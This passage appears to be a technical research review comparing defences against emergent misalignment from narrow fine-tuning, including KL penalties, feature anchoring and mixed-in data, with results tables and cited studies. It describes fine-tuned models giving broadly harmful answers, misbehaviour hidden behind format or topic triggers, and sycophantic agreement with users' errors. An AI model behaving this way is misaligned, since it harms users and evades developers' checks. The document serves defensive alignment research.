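| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training field | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
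| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| 5% random general data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| 5% selected general data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

### What the KL penalty prevents

The KL penalty cut general misalignment from 25.29% to 2.21% on the legal data and from 19.75% to 1.58% on the medical data. Most of these figures come from single runs. A second entry for the legal data with the same settings gives 2.96%, so differences of about one percentage point mean little, but these reductions are far larger. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut misalignment from 40.83% to 5.83% on the legal data and from 35.42% to 2.50% on the medical data.

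The penalty also roughly halved misalignment within the training field. Changing λ shows how closely the two effects are tied together:

| λ | Medical data: general | Medical data: field | Code data: general | Code data: field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 1.1 | 52.5 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 | 0.5 | 50.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
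| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

In the two-weight example at the start, an anchor on the new input reduced the new behaviour and its side effect in equal proportion. In these models, it reduced the side effect proportionally more. On code, λ = 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment and left the trained behaviour almost unchanged. On medicine, the same λ halved the general misalignment without weakening the trained behaviour, but no λ in the sweep removed nearly all of the misalignment without weakening that behaviour.

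One possible explanation is that the penalty works partly like early stopping. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that ending training early usually avoided emergent misalignment completely while keeping over 90% of the performance on the new task. There, too, insecure code was the easier case. Misalignment from medical data appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. If a model first learns the answers in the training data and only later generalises from them, anything that limits training will reduce general misalignment before it reduces task learning. Kaczér and colleagues did not include early stopping in their comparison, so it is unclear how much a frozen copy adds to early stopping, which needs far fewer computing resources.

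### Why the feature distance did nothing

The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect on general misalignment, harmful answers within the field or the model's coherence at any weight from 0.01 to 1. A large enough weight must eventually stop the model from learning anything, so the penalty was most likely too weak throughout this range to affect training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that features are the wrong thing to hold in place, and a feature distance worked well in UniLIP.

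Other uses of frozen features have been more successful or more precise. Azarbal and colleagues tested a model that learned to agree with users' mistakes when trained on arithmetic. They got promising results by penalising changes in the model's features on a separate set of harmless examples. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) selects a few internal features that cause emergent misalignment and compares them with those of a frozen copy of the model on the same inputs. It penalises a feature only when training pushes it beyond its original value in the harmful direction, so the model can otherwise change freely. Misalignment can still return if training continues for long enough.

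### What the penalty costs on harmless tasks

A company would have to apply its defence to every customer, including the great majority whose data is harmless. Kaczér and colleagues therefore tested the defences on three harmless tasks.

The first was arithmetic with redefined operators. In the easiest altered version, plus and times swap meanings, so $(4+2)\times(4\div 2)-2$ equals 8. After plain training, the model scored 30% to 38% on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, it scored 0% to 1%, the same as before training. When the operators kept their normal meanings, the model scored 48% with the penalty, 37% after plain training and 41% before training.

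A conflict with the frozen model is plainly part of the cause, but it doesn't fully explain a score of zero. Take a single digit of the answer, to which the frozen model gives probability $\varepsilon$ and the fine-tuned model gives $p$. The formula in the paper appears to put the fine-tuned model first in the divergence, in which case the loss for that digit is

$$-\ln p + \lambda\Big[p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\Big].$$

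Even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this loss has its minimum at $p \approx 0.69$ when $\lambda = 0.1$. An answer that depended on three such digits would still be right about a third of the time. So either training ended before the model neared the minimum, or the penalty was stronger in practice than its nominal weight, perhaps because the program averaged the two terms over tokens in different ways. Either way, a lower weight might have let the model learn the task, but the arithmetic test used only $\lambda = 0.1$.

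The second task was to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Before fine-tuning, the model never gave an exactly correct answer. Plain training raised the score to 41.60%, and training with the KL penalty raised it to 44.55%. Plain training varied by only about 0.7 points across five repetitions, so the penalty probably helped slightly. The result likely differs from the arithmetic one because the model must learn more Faroese but does not have to unlearn anything it already does with texts.

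The third task was reinforcement learning on school maths with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66% without a KL penalty and to 87.66% with $\beta = 0.1$. With three runs each and 100 test problems, that three-point difference is close to the noise. Heavier penalties clearly lowered accuracy, to 78% at $\beta = 0.3$ and to 61% at $\beta = 1$, which is worse than no training. Persona-vector steering, which had looked better than the KL penalty on the harmful datasets, left the model with only 38% accuracy here at the strength used in the main tests.

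*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when a student model picks up misalignment from a teacher model's outputs. Raising the KL weight from 0.5 to 5 cut misaligned answers from 26.3% to 3.6%, but a measure of fidelity fell from 0.99 to 0.88. Penalising drift along a single harmful direction, with a small tolerance, gave 6.5% misaligned answers and kept fidelity above 0.99. Anchoring the whole output distribution is unnecessarily restrictive if a developer knows which direction to guard, but the KL penalty can be used without that knowledge.

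### Mixing in selected general data

Kaczér and colleagues prefer interleaving, but with carefully chosen examples. To choose them, they first train several models to be misaligned on other datasets. For each harmless question and answer, they then compute

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \delta},$$

where $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the misaligned models' average loss per token on the answer, $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model's loss, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that the original model finds natural and the misaligned models do not. Training on such answers therefore works directly against misalignment. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the model answer ordinary questions incoherently, so a keyword filter removes them.

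Adding 5% of this data reduced general misalignment by about 94% on the smaller model, with no loss of the trained behaviour. It also did little or no harm to performance on arithmetic and Faroese. The method worked on insecure code even though the misaligned models used for selection were trained only on legal, medical and security advice. Selection takes an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

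The weak point of adding selected examples is coherence. The smaller model gave incoherent answers to 13.4% of general questions, compared with 1.3% under the KL penalty. The harmful data cause most of this incoherence, since plain training on them gave 18.1%. The selected examples reduce it only partly. When Kaczér and colleagues increased the added data to 50%, incoherence rose to 26% with random examples but stayed at 13% with selected ones.

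The evidence for selecting the added examples is weaker on the larger model. With 5% added data, average general misalignment was 5.2% with random examples and 4.5% with selected ones, whereas the KL penalty gave 2.8%. Adding 50% selected data lowered misalignment to 0.3% but required much more training compute.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried random questions with answers written by the original model. On the larger model, this kept incoherence to 1.8%, compared with 7.7% for selected data. General misalignment was about the same (5.1%). Marek and colleagues also got better results in their replay experiments when they used the original model's output as the target. Selecting the questions and letting the original model answer them might combine the advantages of both methods, but the comparison did not include that version.

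### Misalignment that mixing may hide

Adding harmless data to the fine-tuning set may limit a model's misbehaviour to certain contexts instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resemble the training data. With the same prompt, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

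A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were harmful fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These results are directly relevant to interleaving, because adding 5% harmless data leaves a mixture that is still about 95% harmful. Kaczér and colleagues used three formats for each question but report one average, which could hide a trigger. A KL penalty on the harmful answers might be less vulnerable, since it acts in the same context where a trigger would work, but none of these studies tested this.

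Sometimes mixing in harmless data fails even on ordinary questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added unrelated conversations to harmful advice about finance, medicine and sport, and the misalignment persisted. Dubiński and colleagues had more success adding harmless data after the harmful training. After 10,000 harmless conversations, the model gave misaligned answers to the coding prompt only 0.41% of the time, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

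### Why narrow misalignment is hard to keep narrow

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer a reason why the harm spreads. They used a KL penalty to train a model that misbehaved only in the field of its training data, so a narrow solution exists. But according to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the work, general misalignment needs a weight change with a smaller norm and is more stable. After a little more training without the penalty, the narrow model becomes generally misaligned.

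In the two-weight example, too, the solution that changed the output on the control input needed the smaller change in the weights. But that example does not reproduce the return to general misalignment. Both solutions fit the new input perfectly, so if the control loss were removed, the gradient would be zero and the weights would stay where they were. A real model would return to the general solution only if something still favoured it. Either the narrow solution fits the training data slightly less well, or another pressure, such as a preference for small weights, moves the model away from it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe Soligo and colleagues' general solution as having lower loss, which supports the first explanation.

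A KL penalty therefore doesn't protect a model permanently. A company that releases a model trained this way, or lets a customer train it further, would need to keep the penalty in place.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of its current solution. No run was clearly better aligned than another that fitted the training data equally well. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

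However, the general solution is not always easier to learn. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, low-rank LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers to general questions, while full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%. They argue that LoRA can change the model too little to learn the flawed code alone, so it shifts the model towards general misbehaviour, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the code without that shift. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still caused broad misalignment, at a rate above 20%. The results come from one family of models, some from single runs, but they are another reason not to treat LoRA as a safeguard. Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results for undefended models may overstate how much broad misalignment insecure code causes under full fine-tuning.

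### Where to apply the penalty

Kaczér and colleagues' penalty suppressed much of the narrow behaviour, while Soligo and colleagues' penalty allowed it. This could be because the penalties were applied to different inputs. A penalty on harmful medical answers opposes every step towards giving them, whereas one on harmless questions from other fields lets the model's medical answers change as long as its other answers stay the same.

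Azarbal and colleagues tested the second arrangement. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and applied a KL penalty on about 300 harmless general conversations, which were the control inputs. Of the seven methods they compared, this penalty and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers gave the best trade-off between misbehaviour on medical questions and alignment elsewhere, though neither removed the trade-off entirely. Ordinary training on the same conversations improved general alignment only when they gave those examples extra weight, and then the model learned less of the medical behaviour.

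Plain mixing failed for Azarbal and colleagues, although interleaving worked for Kaczér and colleagues with almost the same number of examples (5% of 5,400, or about 270). Differences in the data may explain this, since Azarbal and colleagues found that a more varied set of safety examples worked better than their conversations. The misalignment rates are not comparable, because Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer scoring below 80 for alignment as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30.

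The inputs are therefore a good explanation for why a penalty can leave the narrow behaviour intact, and they would account for Soligo and colleagues' result if their penalty also acted outside the harmful field. The strength of the penalty also matters. At λ = 0.03, a penalty on the insecure code itself removed most of the model's misalignment elsewhere but still let it write insecure code.

If the penalty acts on control inputs, the developer must also choose which ones to use. In Azarbal and colleagues' arithmetic test, the model learned to confirm users' wrong answers. On the kind of problem used in training, only examples of correcting mistakes on those same problems prevented this, while examples of correcting mistakes about capital cities did not.

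Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suggest a way to find the inputs most likely to draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the harmful training data in the original model's feature space. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, so the distance predicts harm less accurately for single prompts. But measuring it requires only the frozen model, and a developer could use it to choose control inputs that lie near the harmful data but come from a different field.

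How far misalignment spreads seems to depend more on the kind of request than on its subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built harmful datasets from three fields and four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarising. Misalignment from medical advice spread more readily to advice about money than to summaries of medical texts. Control inputs for a model trained on medical advice should therefore include plenty of advice on other subjects. The choice of data mattered less when repairing a model afterwards. Harmless data from almost any one field and task brought general misalignment close to zero, although an average over ordinary prompts would not reveal the kind of trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found.
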